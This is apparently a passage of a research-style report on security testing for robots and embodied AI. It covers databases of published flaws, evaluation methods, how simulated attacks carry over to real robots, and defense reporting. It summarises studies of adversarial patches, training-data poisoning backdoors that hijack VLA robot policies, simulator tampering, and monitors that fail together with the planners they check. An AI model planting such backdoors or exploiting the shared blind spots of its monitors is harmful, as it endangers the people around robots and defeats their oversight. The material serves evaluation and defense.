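RVSS would distinguish the Vision 60 from the printer more clearly than the CVSS base score would, but it requires someone to judge the danger before knowing what the robot will carry or who will stand near it. CVSS 4.0 handles this more sensibly by letting the operator adjust the score for the site, provided that operators do so.

### Why a database of flaws is not a record of attacks

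Much larger figures come from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. On December 2, 2026, it launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, which uses data up to November 16.

| Finding | Records | Share | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% | Includes drones and AI software |
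| Robot flaws attackable over a network, without a login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% | Many robots may not be on a network that attackers can reach |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% | Some of the others may have fixes that nobody has confirmed |
| Robot flaws with possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% | The group's own judgment, not a count of injuries |

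These are shares of the flaws that people found and published. Let *p* be the true share of flaws that an attacker can exploit from a distance, *d₁* the chance that someone finds and publishes such a flaw, and *d₂* the same chance for all other flaws. The share in the database is then

$$\frac{p\,d_1}{p\,d_1 + (1 - p)\,d_2}$$

If half of all flaws were exploitable from a distance, but researchers were four times as likely to publish those as the rest, the database would show 80%, close to the reported 79.1%. The true share could also be 79% or higher, and we cannot tell which is right from the database alone. The same applies to the finding that only eight of the 1,134 records require touching the hardware, since researchers may have less reason to publish such attacks.

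This distortion is called selection bias, and it also affects the four sets of flaws above. Three concern Unitree, and Laflamme worked on two of those. Researchers can buy Unitree's robots, and the company has encouraged reports by opening a disclosure program in November 2025. According to Paganini, it also paid Laflamme $5,000 for the G1 flaws. A manufacturer that sells only to armies or threatens researchers with lawsuits might have fewer published flaws but worse security.

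The number of records also depends on how people count flaws. VulnCheck describes the G1 Bluetooth entry as several linked weaknesses, although it has one CVE number. Two studies can also report the same weakness. The ten flaws that Huang and colleagues reported include keys written into the Go2's software, and the Unitree Bluetooth flaw of 2025 also affected the Go2, so the two reports may overlap. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* adds that many robot flaws never reach the CVE list.

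The security company VicOne, which helped build the new database, said in 2026 that it had tracked just over 20 public incidents and disclosures in physical AI over 18 months. The database has more than ten times as many robot records. The totals need not conflict, since they cover different periods and probably use different definitions. VicOne has a commercial interest in the subject, and CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, reports that researchers behind a VicOne laboratory organize the community's robot-hacking events. These ties don't justify dismissing the figures, but they are a reason to check how the records were counted.

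An incident rate would require different data:

$$\text{incident rate} = \frac{\text{attacks on robots in use}}{\text{robots in use} \times \text{time}}$$

A database of flaws contains none of these quantities. A flaw in ten laboratory robots counts as one record, and the flaw in Shark's cloud service, which connected to over a million vacuums, could also count as one. The 65.5% therefore does not mean that two-thirds of robots are open to attack, or that anyone has attacked them. INCIBE lists no known exploitation of the three Vision 60 flaws.

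Forecasts of exploitation are probably a poor guide to whether a determined opponent would attack a military robot once, at a chosen moment, because they rely heavily on records of attacks against ordinary computers. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026), for example, uses a standard prediction scale to give the Vision 60's extra-session flaw less than a 1% chance of being exploited in the near future.

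The figure for fixes needs similar care. The community found confirmed fixes for 90% of flaws in AI software, compared with about half of the robot flaws. Robot makers may be slower to repair their products, but they may also publish less about their repairs. INCIBE's record for the Vision 60's missing login tags the advisory link as "patch" but states that no solution has been reported, so a program that counted only tags would mark the flaw as fixed.

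A fix also protects only the robots whose owners install it. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* makes this point about a flaw that Universal Robots patched in the software of its industrial arms. The useful figure for an owner is the share of robots running repaired software. The manufacturer may know that share, but the database doesn't record it.

The number of recorded flaws may rise quickly even if robots don't become less secure. In a March 2026 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that generative AI can now automate much of the work of finding robot flaws, which once required specialist knowledge. Their examples include robotic lawnmowers, powered exoskeletons and window-cleaning robots. If one researcher can examine ten robots in the time one used to take, the database will grow faster, and more people may be able to attack robots.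 An increase in records could therefore reflect better inspection, greater danger or both.

### Why research papers and product flaws differ

Most of the product flaws are in a part of the robot that gets little attention in research on models. In the four sets of product flaws, almost every attack begins with a wireless link, an app or a cloud account. Only six of the 58 attack records in Liu and colleagues' survey involve middleware, networks or cloud services, while 29 involve perception.

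One G1 flaw shows how easily the two can be confused. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes an attack that uses the file-upload function of the robot's chat service. An AI feature created the opening, but the attacker did not have to manipulate the chatbot's answers. A developer who tested only those answers would have missed the flaw.

Research fashion is one explanation for the gap. Huang and colleagues complain that discussion of embodied AI security focuses overwhelmingly on attacks such as malicious prompts. Researchers can download a public VLA and attack it thousands of times in simulation, but a G1 costs about $20,000, and reverse-engineering its software can take months. Laflamme and Peng split the cost of their Go2 and spent a week working on it. A new attack on a VLA is also easier to present as an advance in AI than a missing login, which security engineers have known how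 to prevent for decades.

The other explanation is that learned models have not been in products for long. Researchers can find model flaws only in robots that use such models for something important. Google did not release Gemini Robotics 2 until July 2026, and Huang and colleagues describe the market as being in its early commercial stage. On this view, product records lack attacks on perception and instructions because few robots on sale depend on VLAs, not because VLAs are safe.

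Fashion, along with the decision by Liu and colleagues to leave out most conventional robot security, can explain why their survey contains so few network attacks. Short deployment can explain why product records contain so few attacks on learned models. It cannot be the whole reason, because such attacks are already possible on a robot that people can buy. BT6 used only speech and a printed code to change the behavior of a Go2 running a Google model.

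Record keeping may widen the gap further. A CVE record normally identifies an affected version and, ideally, a version that fixes the problem. This suits a flaw like a missing login, which behaves the same way every time. It is harder to record a flaw, or declare it fixed, when a printed adversarial patch fools a VLA in, say, 60% of trials and only from some angles.

For now, an attacker who wants to control a G1 or a Vision 60 has little reason to design a printed patch if he can get in over the network. Root access could also let him replace the model, so even a VLA that resists every patch would not protect the robot. Fixing the network flaws would make attacks through the camera and microphone more attractive, especially on robots that let a model choose more of their actions.

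## How do the evaluation methods compare?

Most research on learned models uses benchmark trials, in which a robot repeats a set of tasks under attack and the tester counts the outcomes. These trials measure how often an attack works under fixed conditions. The work on the Unitree robots was closer to a penetration test, in which a team tries to break into a product by any route it can find. This kind of test can prove that a way in exists, but it doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds.

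Robot makers also use three methods that don't require anyone to carry out an attack. Formal verification means trying to prove that a mathematical model of the robot has a required property, such as keeping a minimum distance from people, or to find a counterexample. Hazard analysis starts from harm that must not happen and works back to its possible causes. In conformity assessment, the manufacturer or an outside body checks whether the product and its documents meet the requirements of a law or standard.

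| Method | Input | What counts as a result | Objectives it suits | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trials | A robot or simulator, a set of tasks and a list of attacks | The rate of each outcome, with and without the attack | Integrity and availability; physical safety if the tester measures force or distance; privacy if people agree on the right answers | Whether an attacker could get the access that the test assumes |
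| Penetration test | A finished product, permission and a time limit | A demonstrated way in, and what the team reached | Confidentiality, and the integrity and availability of software and networks | How often an attack would work, or that no other way in exists |
| Formal verification | A model of the robot, a property and a set of assumptions | A proof or a counterexample | Physical safety, and access rules that protect integrity and confidentiality | Whether the real robot satisfies the assumptions |
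| Hazard analysis | A description of the robot and its surroundings, and a list of unacceptable harms | Dangerous scenarios and the safeguards each one needs | Physical safety, and the availability of stop functions | Whether the safeguards work, or how many attackers will try |
| Conformity assessment | The product, its documents and test reports, and a set of rules | A yes or no for each requirement | Any objective that the rules cover | Resistance to attacks that the rules and tests leave out |

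Researchers cannot test the gravest risks on people, as Li and colleagues point out in *Safety in Embodied AI*, but hazard analysis can cover them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established technique, examines each command a machine can receive. For the household robot's stop command, the analyst considers what happens if it never arrives, comes at the wrong moment, comes late or ends too soon. The analyst can then consider who might cause each failure on purpose. Feng and colleagues recommend analyzing accidents and attacks together, because separate assessments can miss risks that arise between software, sensors and motors.

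A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases no analyst thought of, but those assumptions may not hold in practice. *Not an Accident* (2026) tested collision-avoidance filters for humanoids, including control barrier functions, and found attacks in simulation that made them fail. The same kind of failure occurred on a real humanoid with every filter tested. The hardware test used one randomly chosen attack per filter, only the robot's upper body, and one stationary obstacle, so it is good evidence that the failures are real but doesn't provide a failure rate.

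### One log and five objectives

Suppose a tester gives the household robot 100 errands while tampering with its camera feed. The robot fails 70 of them. It reaches the attacker's goal in 12 runs, ends 25 by stopping, and exceeds a contact force limit in 6. A run can count in more than one of these categories.

| Objective | Most useful figure | What the tester still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 12 runs reached the attacker's goal | How often the robot does this without the attack |
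| Availability | 25 runs ended in a stop | How many stops had a good reason, and how long every errand took |
| Physical safety | 6 runs exceeded the contact limit | The force, the body part and what the robot was holding |
| Confidentiality | None | A record of who could read the robot's data |
| Privacy | None | A test of what a recipient could learn about people |

The 70 failures also reflect a loss of integrity, but interpreting them requires a clean baseline, and they are weaker evidence of the attacker's control than the 12 hijacked runs.

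The 25 stops are harder to interpret because some may be false alarms and others may have prevented a collision. The log also has no times, so it doesn't show delays.

The four figures add up to 113, although there were only 100 runs. A robot that carries a pan to the attacker's chosen spot, presses it too hard against the counter and then stops could count under all four headings. The number of runs with at least one problem is somewhere in the range

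$$70 \le N_{\text{any}} \le 100$$

and only a record of each run can narrow this down. Even if no runs overlapped, the total would be meaningless, because it would count a late glass of water and a bruised hand as equal.

The attacker could have copied every camera image without changing any of these figures. The confidentiality and privacy rows should therefore read "not tested," because a zero would be misleading. To fill them in, the tester would need to examine the data leaving the robot and run tests such as membership inference.

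The log also begins with the attacker already in control of the camera feed. A penetration tester would have to find out whether an outsider can gain that control. A hazard analyst would examine the six hard contacts individually, since one missing safeguard might explain them all.

### Twenty trials without a successful attack

Now suppose that a tester tries another attack 20 times and it never works. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

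$$(1 - p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

so the attack could still work up to about 14% of the time. To bring this bound below 1%, the tester would need 299 trials without a success. If resetting the kitchen and running the errand takes five minutes, that is about 25 hours of work.

Twenty trials is realistic for research on real robots. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), for example, compared simulated and real performance from 20 starting configurations per task. It reports Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a success rate. The two-sided interval is slightly wider than the one-sided interval and would have an upper limit of 16.8% for zero successes in 20 trials.

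The calculation requires the trials to be independent, and repeating the same trial may add little information. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) reports 360 trials on a real arm, with three objects, two control policies per object, 20 object positions and three repeats. In 116 of the 120 combinations of object, policy and position, all three repeats had the same outcome. Each policy's 60 trials with an object therefore give little more information than 20 would. The paper sensibly reduces each set of three repeats to one majority result.

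The 14% bound applies only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who studies the robot and changes tactics. Suppose a printed pattern fools the robot from one spot in a thousand. Twenty random placements have a 2% chance of including that spot, so the tester will probably record no successes. But an attacker who searches for the spot and finds it can succeed nearly every time.

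*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes a similar point about safety monitors in radio networks. The monitors' guarantees assume that measurement errors are absent or random, but an attacker introduces errors deliberately.

More random trials would not solve this problem. In a better test, a skilled attacker knows the defense and has a fixed number of attempts, and the evaluators report the most damaging attack found. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting how many queries an attack needed and what access it required. A result such as "no success after 10,000 queries" describes how much effort the robot withstood, but a more patient attacker might still succeed.

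### Three levels of testing

Liu and colleagues propose testing attacks and defenses at three levels. Level 1 uses standard simulators, where researchers can repeat thousands of runs and know the exact final state. Level 2 adds realistic sensing to test whether a digital attack still works after passing through a real camera or microphone. Level 3 uses a real robot in a closed loop.

To test a pattern that hides a stool, for example, the tester would first try it in a simulated kitchen. The tester would then print it, photograph it from different angles and under different lights, and give the photographs to the model. Finally, the robot would drive toward a real stool. For dangerous tests with a real robot, Liu and colleagues recommend safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

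Many studies test only at Level 1. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests misleading stickers in a simulated home, explains that a robot and several furnished rooms cost more than most academic groups can afford. Most of Lu and colleagues' patch tests were also at Level 1, while Burbano and colleagues ran a Level 2 test with photographs from a robotic car.

The precautions at Level 3 also affect the results. In the simple spring model of a collision, force is proportional to speed, so an arm at a quarter of its normal speed would hit a dummy with a quarter of the force. A slower arm also has more time to correct a mistake. The tester therefore has to estimate what would happen at full speed, which brings back some of the uncertainty that testing on a real robot was meant to remove.

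### Do simulated attacks work on real robots?

The most direct evidence comes from a small wheeled robot steered by a neural network that uses camera images. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, added small regions of noise to these images in simulation, then tried some of the same changes on the real robot. When a change caused a failure in simulation, it also caused one on the real robot 95% of the time. But only 67% of the changes that made the real robot fail also caused a failure in simulation.

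Twenty-eight changes looked harmless in simulation but caused real failures. This count and the two percentages imply about 57 correctly predicted failures and three false alarms. Testing only the successful simulated attacks on the real robot would have missed a third of the harmful ones. Level 3 should therefore include some attacks that failed at Level 1. The exact percentages depend on which changes the researchers selected, and the robot did not use a VLA.

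Three studies compare attacks on VLAs in simulation and on real arms. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker places a small sphere with a specially designed surface in the robot's view. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned only 1% of the training data to build a backdoor that redirects the robot to a different task. *AttackVLA* includes a similar backdoor, tested on π0-FAST.

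*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* tests an attack on the simulator. The attacker alters the hidden shape that the simulator uses to calculate contact with an object, so the robot learns to grasp a shape that the real object doesn't have. The table shows the success rates.

| Study | What the attack columns count | Simulation, no attack | Simulation, attack | Real robot, no attack | Real robot, attack |
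|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, π0 | Tasks completed | 75.8% | 37.2% | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, RDT | Tasks completed | 58.0% | 26.6% | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* | Objects picked up | 87.7% | 33.3% | 93.3% | 31.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, π0.5 | Attacker's goal reached | 93.2% | 80.3% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| *AttackVLA*, backdoor | Attacker's goal reached | 75.5% | 48.2% | 60.0% | 50.0% |

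Yang and colleagues report that their attack kept 81.4% of its simulated effect on a real robot with RDT and 82.2% with π0. These figures compare drops in percentage points, but the real robot completed fewer tasks than the simulated one even without the sphere. If the drops are measured relative to success without the sphere, π0's success rate fell by 51% in simulation and 53% on the real robot, and RDT's fell by 54% and 59%, so the attack did not weaken. The paper doesn't give the number of real trials. It also doesn't compare the sphere with a plain one, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the surface design.

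Huang and colleagues' backdoor test shows a similar pattern. The real arm reached the attacker's goal in 46 of 80 trials and completed its normal task in 48 of 80. The attack's lower success rate on hardware than in simulation may therefore reflect the arm's general unreliability more than resistance to the attack. The real and simulated tasks differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

Some attacks do weaken on hardware. Another backdoor in *AttackVLA*, which makes the arm stay still, worked in 94% of simulated trials on π0-FAST but in only 20% of real ones. With a printed patch, the failure rate was higher on the real arm (42.5%) than in simulation (24.75% on average), but this may not mean the patch worked better on hardware. The arm in the backdoor test failed 40% of its tasks with no trigger present. If the untampered model was about as unreliable, the patch had almost no effect.

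These studies support taking simulated attacks seriously, but they don't establish a general rate at which attacks that work in simulation also work on real robots. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that worked on a real robot than attacks that didn't.

A simulator that predicts how robots perform under normal conditions may not predict how they perform under attack, because an attack may exploit a detail of lighting or contact that hardly affects the ranking of policies under normal conditions. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a learned simulator to score eight control policies, and its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. A high correlation does not mean that the scores themselves are accurate, since a simulator that halved every real score would have a perfect correlation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*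 (2026) also checks whether the simulator ranks the policies in the right order, and it gives more weight to ranking mistakes between policies whose real performance differs widely.

For individual tasks, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. In one of its examples, which involved no attacker, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. A study of attacks also needs to measure this ordinary gap.

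### What a defense test has to report together

Suppose a new defense prevents all 12 hijacks in the invented log by making the robot stop. Successful attacks on integrity fall from 12 to zero, but stops could rise from 25 to 37. The owner is probably safer, but she still doesn't get her water. Reporting only the fall in integrity attacks would make the defense appear to have no drawback.

Let ASR₀ be the attack success rate without the defense and ASR_d the rate with it. The reduction is

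$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \text{ASR}_0 - \text{ASR}_d$$

Liu and colleagues recommend reporting this together with the loss of clean success, false stops, added delay, how often the defense intervenes, and how often the robot recovers. *AttackVLA* gives an extreme example of why this is necessary. A protective instruction reduced a backdoor's average success rate from 75.35% to zero, but the robot then failed every normal task as well.

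A detection rate that counts late alarms as successes doesn't show whether a monitor raises alarms in time. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested a monitor that locks a robot arm's brakes when it detects trouble. After some strong disturbances, the arm left the region the monitor was meant to keep it in within 35 to 39 control steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

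Testers should report recovery separately because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a robot that stops safely may not be able to resume its task. If the household robot stops with a full glass in its gripper, the tester should record whether it can set the glass down, whether it needs help and how long the owner waits.

A fair comparison also needs a harmless version of each test. *EnvTrap* (2026) arranges objects so that an ordinary action becomes dangerous, then runs the robot in matching layouts without the danger. On real robots, it used 60 trials per condition for each of two VLAs. Both rarely caused hazardous outcomes in the harmless layouts, so general clumsiness doesn't explain the accidents in the dangerous ones.

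Liu and colleagues also want every type of attack tested on the same tasks, chosen because the robot can complete them without an attack. *Not What You Asked For* likewise excludes episodes that its robot fails when it isn't attacked. On real hardware, one successful run is not enough to choose a task, because the robot may well fail the same task on another run, even with no attacker.

### Monitors that share a weakness

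Many defenses use a second program to check the first. Suppose an attack fools the household robot's planner 10% of the time, and the monitor misses 10% of bad plans. If the two failures are independent, a bad plan gets through 1% of the time. If they have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} = 0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

A correlation of 0.3 raises the rate to 3.7%. If the monitor fails in exactly the same cases as the planner, it gives no protection and the rate is 10%.

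Liu and colleagues warn that a planner and its monitor may use the same model family, similar instructions or the same corrupted information about the world. Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), which concerns power grids, cites experiments in which separately developed versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also notes that designs in which a trusted monitor supervises an untrusted controller generally assume that the monitor sees the true state.

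Replacing the language model in the household robot's monitor with another company's might help against a trick that works on only one model, but not if both models received the same forged image. Like any plan checker, the monitor also needs evidence that the attacker has to falsify separately.

A tester can measure this dependence directly by running the attack against the whole system, selecting the runs in which the attack fooled the planner, and calculating how often the monitor missed the problem in those runs. That rate is more useful than the monitor's average miss rate on unrelated bad plans. Gao and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both separately and together, because one shared fault can defeat several of them.

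Liu and colleagues also recommend recording the size of the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the defense to hold. A short program that cuts power above a speed limit may depend on one sensor and one switch, while a cloud-based judge also depends on a camera, a network, an account system and a large model.

The simulator can also share a weakness with the robot. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, policies trained with the tampered objects succeeded 90.5% of the time in the same tampered simulator but only 31.7% of the time on the real arm. A developer who used the same files for training and testing would have no reason to suspect anything wrong. Testing with object files from an independent source could reveal the problem before anyone built or bought the robot.

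### One score or five results?

A single security score would be convenient. A family choosing a home robot is unlikely to read five test reports, and a company with hundreds of flaws needs a way to decide which to fix first, which is why CVSS is so widely used. Supporters can also argue that every buyer eventually weighs the security objectives together when deciding whether to buy the robot. A published formula would at least show how much each objective counts.

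The difficulty is that the weights can decide the result. Suppose two invented robots receive scores out of 100 for each objective.

| | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality | Privacy | Physical safety | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Robot B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Robot A has the better average, but most parents of a toddler would be wise to choose Robot B. Rating each robot by its lowest score avoids this problem, but it gives a manufacturer no credit for improving its other scores. It also assumes that a 40 for physical safety and a 40 for privacy are equally bad, which no experiment can establish.

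There is also no good way to account for missing tests in an overall score. For example, the invented log contains nothing about confidentiality or privacy. Leaving them out of the average would reward a manufacturer for not testing them, while scoring them as zero would treat an untested robot as if it had failed.

Separate results are better than a single score because buyers can apply their own weights to them but cannot recover five results from one number. A hospital might give most weight to availability and privacy, and a factory to physical safety. For buyers who want something simpler, a label could show whether the robot passed, failed or was not tested against a minimum standard for each objective. As in a conformity assessment, strong encryption would not make up for an arm that hits people too hard.
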